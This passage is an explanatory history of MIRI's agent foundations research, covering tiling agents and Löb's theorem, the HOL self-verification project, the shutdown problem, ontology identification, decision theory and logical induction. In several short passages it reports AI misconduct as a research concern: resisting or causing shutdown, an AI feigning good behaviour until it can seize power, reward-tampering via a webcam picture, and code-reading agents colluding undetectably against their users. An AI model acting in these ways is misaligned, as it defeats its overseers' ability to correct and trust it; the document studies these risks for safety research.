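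If *t* + 1 levels are available, the extra level lets the programmers conclude that anything provable from *t* levels is true, so any update the system accepts will be safe through *t* further updates. Counting the update itself, the original system is safe through *t* + 1. Each update uses up one level and leaves one fewer update to cover, so the two numbers fall together. The statement to be proved is the same in every generation because it covers every *t*. In the discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one contributor explained that such an agent "can always tile" because it never learns anything about the length of its chain.

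Fallenstein worked with Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to carry this out in HOL, a family of programs for writing and checking proofs. They started from a copy of HOL's logic that Kumar and others had already defined inside HOL, along with a proof that everything provable in the copy is true in every structure that satisfies its axioms (a "model"). They then wrote software that builds a model in which each statement in the copy means the same as the corresponding statement in HOL itself. If the copy proves φ, then φ is true in that model and therefore in HOL.

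This does not contradict Gödel, because HOL has to assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, and the copy does not. Such a cardinal is an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. For model polymorphism, each level of trust corresponds to another of these cardinals inside a larger one. Justifying the method for every *t* takes a much stronger assumption, though one that set theorists often use.

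The software can produce a trust statement for almost any sentence, even a false one, since the statement claims only that the sentence is true if the copy proves it. But Fallenstein and Kumar left building a system that modifies itself to future work. An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy noticed that they also had no working proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating program would seem to need. The reviewer warned that the approach might fail at a larger scale in ways hard to predict.

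According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein thought that people who worked only on the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The project supported this view, because its worst difficulty came from a feature of HOL that the theoretical work had not revealed. The next step was to build toy agents in HOL, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. By September 2016 Soares was describing that work as slow, because HOL itself needed further development. He said that MIRI wanted to show that useful self-verification was possible in practice, and to encourage other researchers to make tools that could handle systems that change themselves. He added that MIRI did not intend to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

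### Whether real AI would have the problem

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes reviews of the HOL paper by two of its technical advisers, who both doubted that practical AI would run into the Löbian obstacle. One expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it is useful but do not decide everything by proving theorems. The other shared the scepticism of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to refine the tiling work in 2012, and thought that a probabilistic reasoner could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use. For example, a person who has usually been right about directions can reasonably rely on their sense of direction without proving that it never fails. The second adviser also thought, based on the recent history of AI,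 that nobody was likely to understand the reasoning of practical systems well enough for proofs of this kind.

Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that would not work, "the approximation probably won't work too well either". He had some evidence that the trouble goes beyond formal proof. In 2013 Christiano had devised a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. Yudkowsky introduced it in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* as a fundamentally new approach to Löb's theorem. But Fallenstein later showed that it was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems, so replacing certainty with probability was not enough to make self-trust safe.

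This example shows one probabilistic system failing, but Soares's argument requires that successful heuristics approximate something that fails. He did not really believe they would. He agreed with the adviser that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they built, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would not have analogous problems. He noted that people "more-or-less trust themselves most of the time". He wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and he thought MIRI's forthcoming work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was a step towards doing so.

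That makes the Löbian obstacle much less likely to stop real AI, but it is not a reason to think self-modification will be safe. Human self-trust is a weak precedent, since nobody has repeatedly rewritten their own brain and kept the same values. Soares thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more optimistic than the advisers that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI came first.

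Developers have since built self-improving systems that do without proofs. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one that the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Sakana considered the original Gödel machine's proof requirement impractical. In its version, large AI models propose changes to an agent's code, and the program searches for changes that improve measured performance, keeping a growing library of different agents. This supports the advisers' prediction about how practical AI would work, but it also renews Yudkowsky's doubts about relying on tests.

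### Tiling after 2018

In MIRI's November 2018 update, Nate Soares announced that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he was not putting much time into writing papers. The paper does not seem to have appeared. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for earlier work on agents that reason by proof. It does not mention a solution or cite a paper by Soares on one.

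*Understanding Trust* defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if an agent built that way trusts its own later versions. The definition also applies between people and machines. Alignment becomes the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system's decisions, and an AI that trusted people in this sense would not interfere if they tried to modify it or switch it off.

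Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that some of them would. The agents in these proofs use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

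In the simplest case, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. For any plan that involves rewriting itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the rewrite. If results depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is sound but not very interesting, because the agent has already settled every future action and never has to trust a successor. According to the Vingean principle, a parent cannot settle a smarter successor's actions in advance.

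Demski and colleagues therefore turned to an agent that chooses one response at a time and knows only the rule that will produce its other responses, not the responses themselves. They obtained a similar result, but only under five assumptions. One is that each rewrite changes a single response and cannot set off further rewrites. Another is that the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the best choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

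They think logical induction may help remove these assumptions, because it deals with reasoners that have not had time to work out everything that follows from their beliefs. They have only conjectures about how to do this, and they expect even the improved theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

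## Highly reliable agent design as a demand for formal understanding

The work on self-trust belonged to a larger programme that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein called highly reliable agent design (HRAD). It aimed to describe, completely and in principle, how an agent should model the world, reason and decide. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the first version of MIRI's research agenda, set out the standard of assurance behind the programme. Because mistakes with a smarter-than-human system could be catastrophic, they thought that testing would not be enough, even if it was extensive and everyone felt strongly that the system would keep working outside the tests. The developers would also need a "formal understanding" of why it should behave well in use.

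Soares and Fallenstein define formal understanding as developers knowing precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why this practical system should solve it. Nobody can explain why a system works before it exists, so they left the second requirement for later and concentrated on stating the problem. Even complete success at HRAD would therefore have met only the first requirement.

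The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, shows how formal understanding differs from proof. Its engineers knew exactly what perfect chess was and could explain why looking many moves ahead and estimating the resulting positions should come close to it, though nobody proved that Deep Blue would play well. HRAD researchers were working to specify what it means for an agent in the real world to pursue any goal well. Any theorem about an AI would need this as part of its specification, but they were not trying to prove such a theorem.

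The agenda does not cover program verification, which means proving that code meets its specification. Soares and Fallenstein considered it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but many other researchers were already working on it. They softened their demands slightly between versions. In 2014 they wrote that in safety-critical applications "it is crucial that the theory come first", and later they asked only for "certain theoretical insights" to come first. MIRI changed the agenda's title in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting, on machine-learning systems.

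### The rest of the agenda

Highly reliable agent design was one of three parts of MIRI's technical research agenda. The other two were error tolerance, or building agents that let people correct them, and value specification, or giving agents good goals.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated error tolerance with the shutdown problem. The programmers want an agent to switch itself off when someone presses a button, but to have no reason to cause or prevent the press. An agent that gets a low score for being switched off has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, while one that gets a high score has a reason to press it itself. Nobody had found a fully satisfactory set of preferences between these extremes.

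For value specification, MIRI's researchers expected that agents would have to learn values from examples, because nobody could write down everything people care about. Suppose the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest lesson might be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and an agent could satisfy that value by building smiling puppets. A better agent would notice that the examples did not settle whether the happy things had to be human, and would ask.

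A highly reliable agent with a bad goal would pursue that goal reliably, so HRAD could not make AI safe on its own. Soares and Fallenstein gave HRAD the most space because it offered the most questions that people could start work on, and that space does not measure its share of the danger. They divided it into four topics. Research on realistic world-models covers how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains it. Decision theory is about what makes one action the best available. Work on logical uncertainty covers how to reason well without time to work out everything that follows from what one knows. Vingean reflection includes the tiling work.

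### Why Soares expected theory to help

Soares defended this choice of problems in *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), a LessWrong essay from July 2015. He began from the premise that it is dangerous to build a powerful AI system without understanding why it works. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and combines its most successful designs, to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One of the circuits used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, rather than using the capacitors that a human engineer would have relied on. It would have been useless in a room with no other computers. If Bird and Layzell had tested only on a simulated board without radio waves, they would have had no warning that a circuit could work this way.

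This is good evidence that tests can miss something important, but theories can too. An engineer with a perfect theory of oscillators that left out radio would have been just as surprised. Understanding the search would have been more useful. A genetic algorithm keeps any circuit that scores well, however it works, so an engineer should expect circuits that exploit anything available to them. Soares wanted people to understand the searches of far more intelligent systems in this way before running them.

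To find research problems, he asked what people would still be unable to do if the task were much easier, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. He kept the problems that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine. Computer vision did not qualify, because an AI that was good at engineering but had poor vision could still write better vision software. Reliable reasoning did qualify, because an AI that reasoned unreliably would be a bad choice to design a reliable one.

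A task is also hard to delegate if one cannot state it. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that someone who knows probability theory could ask a machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning, while someone who had never heard of probability could only ask for good ways to change one's mind. The agenda was meant to cover only tools for alignment, but they conceded that a better theory of reasoning might also make it easier to build powerful AI of any kind.

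Most of these problems lacked even an unbounded solution, a method that would work given unlimited computing power. Soares used the history of chess to show why such solutions matter. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He reasoned that a machine could not play chess because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move has to follow from the one before. Poe was right that a person was hiding in the Turk, but in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess given enough time.

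The method is easiest to see in a smaller game. Two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A player who faces one or two sticks wins at once. A player who faces three has to leave one or two, and so loses. A player who faces four or five can leave three, and so wins. Working backwards like this shows who can win from any pile, and it reveals a shortcut, which is to leave a multiple of three whenever possible. With 1,000 sticks, the right move is to take one, leaving 999.

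A perfect chess program would follow every line of play to its end and work backwards in the same way. No real computer could do this, so practical programs stop after some number of moves and estimate who is ahead. Because engineers had Shannon's method, they knew what the estimates were supposed to approximate. It still took them nearly half a century to build Deep Blue. Soares argued that someone as confused as Poe would not have been ready to start that work.

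He also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to use it on, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability firm foundations after centuries of reasoning that led to paradoxes. Another example was Shane Legg's thesis, which described how to use unlimited computing power to solve any reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. The founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought, counted the thesis among four signs that it was time to start work on human-level AI.

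These examples are all successes, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does. Practice has also come before theory many times, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged. People ran steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a good theory of them. But they could learn from boilers that exploded, and Soares did not think people could learn about superintelligence that way.

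### A Jupiter-sized computer that cannot make diamonds

Soares asked his readers to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access, laboratories and robotic factories. Its goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the example, nobody minds what the computer takes apart to get the carbon. He claimed that nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue this goal.

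The program would have to model the world, predict what would happen under each possible plan, and choose the plan whose predicted future contained the most diamond. AIXI, the idealised reward-seeking agent, does something similar for reward. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, used a formula from Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores an agent *A* across every possible environment *M*:

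score(*A*) = Σ<sub>*M*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*M*)</sup> × R<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*)

Each environment *M* is a computer program, ℓ(*M*) is its length in bits, and R<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*) is the total reward that the agent collects in it. The power of two is Solomonoff's weighting, which gives simpler environments more weight. The program's output includes the reward, so one could in principle run *M* and add up the total.

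To score a diamond maximiser, one would replace the total reward with the total amount of diamond in *M*. But nobody can tell which part of such a program stands for an atom, a difficulty Yudkowsky had raised with Karnofsky. Soares called it the ontology identification problem. An ontology here is the set of things a description treats as existing, and the problem is to find the things a goal is about inside a model that may describe the world in quite different terms. Rewarding the agent for seeing diamonds through a webcam would not help, because the agent could put a picture of diamonds in front of the lens.

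The article *ontology identification* works through a more promising attempt, in which the programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. They allow the agent to consider only simulated universes of atoms, where each atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. They can then easily measure diamond by counting the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

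Then the agent sees the results of experiments in quantum physics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. The agent cannot do this, because none of its hypotheses contains protons. The simplest universe of indivisible atoms that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that simulation. Its actual behavior is hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect it to make real diamonds.

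Giving the agent today's physics would only postpone the problem, since that physics may also be incomplete. The problem could arise even without new physics, if the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamond in its memory.

Carrying the goal over to a new model also takes judgement. An agent that has learned about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The article compares this to people deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have only some of a person's mental abilities. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, which may represent them as made of carbon atoms too.

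One possible solution is to restrict the agent to models that people know how to read, such as networks of causes and effects. The agent could then look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the best network might simulate some other program, and the diamonds would be hidden again.

### An agent inside the world it models

The diamond example can assume that the computer is separate from the universe, which leaves out the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. MIRI's researchers called this problem naturalized induction. AIXI cannot represent such a world, and neither can a smaller version that could run on a real computer. Suppose a predictor considers only programs that take at most a million steps per turn, and it runs a thousand of them to that limit. The predictor then takes a billion steps per turn, so a program that simulated a world containing it would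 need at least as many. None of the programs it considers can run that long, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

Soares also invented a game that AIXI's framework cannot describe. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or take all ten by working out a code, which requires an enormous amount of computing. A thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. The agent's best choice depends on how much heat its thinking produces, but in AIXI's framework the agent affects its environment only through the actions it outputs, so its thinking cannot heat anything. Soares could not yet state the real problem exactly, partly because nobody knew how to specify which worlds contain a given agent.

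### Where the reasoning takes place

To explain how solving such problems would make a real AI system safer, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor distinguished in 2017 between two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning uses methods that the designers understand. Those methods produce subsystem reasoning, but the designers do not understand how it works. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the search through possible moves and the training procedure are top-level. Whatever the trained neural network does when it suggests a move is subsystem reasoning.

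Evolution is a more worrying example. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, and it produced human brains, which are much better at planning than natural selection is. Soares and Fallenstein observed that people do not turn against contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

In Taylor's version of the argument for HRAD, the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will need to be good at planning towards goals. If nobody understands how good planning works, it will develop inside subsystems, with whatever goals training happened to produce, and those goals will probably conflict with what people want. With a theory of good reasoning, designers could build the planning into the top level, where they could see the goal and work out when the reasoning would fail. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* similarly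 favors an equation that defines general intelligence over an "impressive but poorly-understood code kludge".

This argument could fail in several ways. An AI system might be able to change history by planning only within a narrow field, as AlphaGo does. Training might shape the goals of subsystems well enough. Or there might be no theory of good reasoning simple enough for people to find. Taylor acknowledged that MIRI had based its choice of topics mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for. Even if designers did build the planning into the top level, they would still have to give it the right goal.

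### The objections of 2015 and the success of deep learning

Jacob Cannell, who replied to Soares on LessWrong, thought MIRI was looking for exact solutions in a field that had none. He compared modern AI to computer graphics, in which programmers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment. Soares replied that he did not expect exact solutions either. He said the expert systems of the 1970s had also relied on ad hoc rules until Judea Pearl and others showed how to represent causes and probabilities in networks. He thought AI still lacked other ideas as important as that one. Cannell answered that Pearl's networks had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere.

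Cannell also asked why people could not test for safety early, perhaps on a hundred childlike AIs, and keep the safest designs as the AIs became more intelligent. The tests could take place in a simulation without the AIs knowing. David Krueger, another commenter, doubted that experiments would be enough, because an AI that wanted power might behave well until it had a nearly foolproof plan. This is a good reason not to rely on early tests alone, but they could still catch an AI that tried to take power too soon. Soares agreed that extensive testing was essential.

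Kaj Sotala worried instead that assuming unlimited computing power would lead researchers to work on the wrong problem. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single, fully detailed model of the world, so when that model changes, the diamonds may disappear from it. An agent with limited resources would need several models, perhaps one with diamonds, one with atoms and one with quantum fields, and would switch between them as needed. Its designers would have to make sure that the models stayed connected and that the goal applied in all of them. Sotala expected ordinary AI research to solve this problem, because any generally intelligent system would need the solution.

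He seems to have been largely right about the models. Large language models can discuss diamonds as jewels, as crystals or as arrangements of electrons, and their developers built them without a theory of ontology identification. But an AI can understand what diamonds are without having the goal of making them. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that designers would have to build a system to pursue its operators' intentions, not just to work out what they were.

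Soares had expected that a programmer from the future could explain how an AI builds models at several levels. He asked whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The neural net answer turned out to be much closer to the truth. Another commenter wrote that nobody sincerely believed that self-improving superintelligence made of neural networks was "right around the corner". In 2025, a reader called that remark "deeply ironic".

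The success of deep learning undermines the rest of the essay less than it may seem to. Soares thought people already knew how, with unlimited computing power, to make a system that answers questions about pictures and conversations or collects reward. In a footnote to the version on MIRI's own website, he called deep learning a powerful tool for problems of this kind. Developers train language models largely to predict text and to earn reward, and Solomonoff and Hutter had solved idealised versions of both problems by 2000. Soares thought people lacked a theory of how to make a system pursue a chosen goal in the world, and nobody has found one by training larger networks.

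He and Fallenstein also wrote that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might become superintelligent without the theory, but were unlikely to be alignable. Soares later told Taylor that he would be considerably less worried if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build highly capable AI. The rapid progress of systems that nobody fully understands is therefore the situation they feared, and it cannot by itself refute their claim about safety. To refute it, someone would have to show that people can have good reasons to trust a very powerful system without such a theory.

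This progress doesn't confirm the claim either, since people who expect training and testing to be enough for safety also expected capabilities to grow. But it does make assurance harder to achieve through HRAD. Krueger pointed out in 2015 that researchers understood their training methods fairly well but not the solutions those methods found, and that safety depended on the solutions. If the most powerful AI systems do most of their reasoning inside trained networks, a theory of ideal reasoning can provide assurance only if someone can connect it to what those networks do.

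## Two open problems worked through: decisions and logical uncertainty

The results of research on highly reliable agent design are easiest to see in decision theory and logical uncertainty. MIRI's researchers defined the problem of choosing an action more precisely and solved some special cases. They got further with uncertainty about mathematics. By September 2016 they had a precise definition of good reasoning under such uncertainty, an algorithm that satisfies it, and many theorems about any reasoner that satisfies it.

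### Choosing between actions when only one is possible

Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that the obvious procedure for making a good decision is incomplete even in theory. The procedure is to list the available actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the best. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so it will take only one action in any given situation. To compare that action with the others, it has to work out what would happen if it did something it will not do.

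Causal decision theory handles this by imagining the world as it is, changing only the agent's action, and following the effects. That is fine for deciding whether to take an umbrella. It gives a strange answer in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the first player's score is as follows, and the second player's scores mirror it:

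| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 5 | 1 |

Now let the second player be an exact copy of the first, running the same code on the same input. The first player, reasoning causally, assigns a probability *p* to the copy cooperating and treats *p* as fixed, since its own choice can't physically affect the copy. Its expected score is 3*p* if it cooperates and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, if it defects. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *p* for any value of *p*. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and score 1, though both would have scored 3 if they had cooperated.

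Scores of 0 and 5 cannot occur in this game, because they require the same code to give different outputs for the same input. An agent that reasons causally considers them anyway, which is like asking what would happen if two identical, working calculators gave 56 and 54 for 7 × 8.

Defenders of causal decision theory accept the low score. They argue that by the time an agent chooses, its copy will either cooperate or defect, and defecting scores higher in both cases. If the game rewards irrational agents, they consider that a fault in the game. This is a respectable view about what one player should do, but a designer has to decide what program to write. Anyone who expected copies of a program to meet in this game would want the program to cooperate.

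An agent could instead treat its own action as evidence about the copy. The copy certainly makes the same choice, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. But this reasoning can mislead the agent in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a fondness for some harmless food. Eating the food is evidence of having the gene, so the agent may give it up, even though that doesn't change its genes. Soares said his 2015 work with Fallenstein found a simple rule that avoids this mistake and still earns more than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

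### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has an agent choose as if it were setting its program's output everywhere the program runs. Both players run it here, so the agent compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. As in the tiling proofs of 2025, the agent also keeps to whatever it would have committed to in advance, which can be costly. In one example, a reliable stranger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the stranger pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and the stranger asks for the $100. Paying now brings no benefit, but before the toss a plan to pay was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. Critics find it perverse to give up money for the sake of an outcome the agent knows didn't happen.

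Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory in 2017. Their agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results. In a diagram of causes and effects, the function is a separate point, with one arrow to the first player's action and another to the copy's. Setting the function's output to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, so the agent scores 3.

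But neither theory has a general rule for when to draw the second arrow, so a person has to decide. Soares and Fallenstein asked what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, and no general procedure can tell whether two programs always give the same output.

They also asked about a player that does the same thing as the agent only 98 per cent of the time. If that rate holds whichever action the agent takes, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 3, or 2.94, and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5, or 1.08, so the agent should cooperate. But suppose the agent has defected in 98 of its last 100 games against a program that always defects. Their actions have also matched 98 per cent of the time, but cooperating would break the match and score 0. The agent needs to know whether the other player's action would change with its own, which it can't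 learn from the percentage.

Ordinary logic alone does not help, because it counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. If a program in fact defects, then "if it cooperates, it will score 3" is true, and so is "if it cooperates, it will score minus a million." MIRI wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals that would separate the sensible statements of this kind from the silly ones. Soares and Fallenstein thought the lack of such a theory mattered in practice because other agents will often act on well-informed predictions of what an AI system will do. They thought causal reasoning was good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, but that such a system might systematically act in undesirable ways even if it was otherwise aligned.

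In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues solved a special case, in which each player can read the other's source code. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which also made self-trust so hard for proof-based agents. Let φ be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If their theory proves φ, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate, so φ will be true. The theory can prove this from the programs' code, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem it therefore proves φ, and both programs cooperate. The two programs need not be identical, and a program that always defects cannot exploit a FairBot as long as the theory proves only true statements.

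FairBot may search through proofs of any length, but Andrew Critch later obtained a similar result for programs with a limited search. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, warns that AI agents able to read one another's code might collude against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect. It also notes that these programs either find the proof within their search limit or do not, so a strong suspicion that the other player will cooperate makes no difference.

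An agent that could act on strong suspicions would need probabilities for sentences such as "the function I am computing outputs *cooperate*". Either that sentence or its negation is logically impossible, but the agent does not yet know which. Soares therefore regarded logical uncertainty as a prerequisite for a good account of counterfactuals. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought that progress on counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty, but not the reverse.

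### Why a mathematical guess breaks the laws of probability

Someone can know exactly what a computer will calculate and still not know the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. A person who has not done the calculation may be as unsure of the result as of a coin toss, but they can settle the question about the digit by thinking alone, which they cannot do for the coin.

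Ordinary probability theory does not allow this second kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then the rules of arithmetic prove it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". The claim about the digit must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives "the digit is not a 7" probability 1, and the original claim probability 0. Every sentence that can be proved or refuted must likewise have probability 1 or 0, so the natural guess of 10 per cent for the digit violates this law.

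One of the funder's advisers objected that probability theory requires this only if the probabilities respect the logical relations between sentences. Soares agreed. A distribution can treat "φ" and "not φ" as unrelated labels, but it will then be useless for reasoning about logic. The difficulty was to give up some of the logical structure while keeping enough to be useful.

MIRI's researchers published two partial answers in April 2016. *Inductive Coherence* showed how a reasoner can respect logical relations between claims before it knows which claims are true. For instance, if the reasoner can see that exactly one of three claims is true, its probabilities for the three should eventually add up to 1.

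*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* was about learning from frequencies. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should be as confident that some distant digit is a 5 as that it is a 3. But answers to hard questions may arrive very late and in clumps. A standard learning method gives more weight to forecasters that have done well. If one coin toss settles a thousand questions, a forecaster that happened to guess the toss gets credit for a thousand successes, and the learner becomes far too confident. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem, but its guarantee applies only if one of the available forecasters is already the best possible for the questions at hand.

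Each method lacks what the other provides. A reasoner that respects logical relations can still assign a 90 per cent probability to a digit being 7, as long as the other nine digits share the remaining 10 per cent. A reasoner that knows only frequencies cannot respond when a proof shows that one hard claim implies another. Soares thought neither result was particularly compelling on its own, but he was surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two tasks seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

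### Beliefs as prices

A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But a bookmaker can offer such bets to anybody by knowing a mathematical fact that the other person does not. Only someone who knew all of mathematics would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues asked only for protection against bettors with limited computing power.

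They imagine a market with a share for every sentence in some formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. The market sets new prices every day. Meanwhile a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

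A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its orders on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. To see why, take the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". It is true if the price is 49 cents, so everyone should buy, and false if the price is 50 cents, so everyone should sell. No price would satisfy traders who could switch abruptly from buying to selling, but if their orders change gradually, there is a price in between at which they do neither. On a series of such sentences, one for each day, the prices converge to 50 cents.

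A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains at limited risk. More exactly, the trader's holdings have a value each day in every "world" that the theorems published so far have not ruled out by simple logic. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

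A trader can profit without learning which sentences are true. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the trader could repeat this for ever, the market would fail the criterion.

### Selling overpriced digits of π

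One example is a list of claims, one for each day, that each say a particular digit of π is a 7. The positions of the digits grow so fast that each claim takes far longer to check than the one before. Suppose that a tenth of the claims are true, and that no efficient method of selecting claims, even one that uses the prices, gives a different proportion of true ones.

Now suppose the market keeps pricing the day's claim at 15 cents. A trader can sell a share, which means taking 15 cents now and promising to pay $1 if the claim is true. Nine times in ten the trader keeps the 15 cents, and one time in ten it loses 85 cents, so its average gain is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 85, or 5 cents. A thousand completed sales should earn it about $50.

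Selling a share every day would still not count as exploiting the market. Suppose that after 1,000 days the deductive process has settled only ten of the claims. The trader has 990 promises outstanding, and in one of the remaining worlds the other 990 claims are all true, so the trader loses 990 × 85 cents, or $841.50, on them. This possible loss grows without limit as the answers take longer to arrive.

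The trader should therefore sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles the claim, and only then sell another. It never has more than 85 cents at risk on open claims. It may lose money at first if several early digits are 7s. But its choice of days is an efficient way of picking out claims, so in the long run a tenth of the claims it bets on are true. Its total winnings eventually climb past every amount, so there is a limit to how far they ever fall. Because the trader has limited losses and unlimited gains, it exploits the market.

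Two technical adjustments complete the argument. The trader might take too long to find out whether the deductive process has settled a claim, so it uses a quick check that may detect a settled claim late but never treats an open one as settled. The amount it sells must also rise gradually with the price. For example, it could sell nothing at 12.5 cents, half a share at 13.75 cents and a whole share at 15 cents, while keeping its open sales to one share in total.

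Garrabrant and colleagues work through the opposite case, in which the price is too low and the trader buys, and the two proofs mirror each other. A logical inductor cannot keep making either mistake forever, so its price for the day's claim must approach 10 cents, long before anybody can compute the digit. As the answers arrive, each claim's price moves to $1 or $0.

### An algorithm that no trader can beat

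Garrabrant and colleagues proved that there is a computable set of prices that none of these traders can exploit. Their proof describes a program that simulates the traders and sets prices to counter their trades.

1. The program goes through a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. On day *n* it uses the first *n* of them.
2. It gives each trader a series of budgets, $1, $2, $3 and so on, and treats each budget as a separate account. If a trade could take an account below its budget in any remaining world, the program scales the trade down.
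3. It adds all the accounts together into one large "trading firm". The account of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets the weight 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. These weights shrink so quickly that all the accounts together can never lose more than $2.
4. It looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true.

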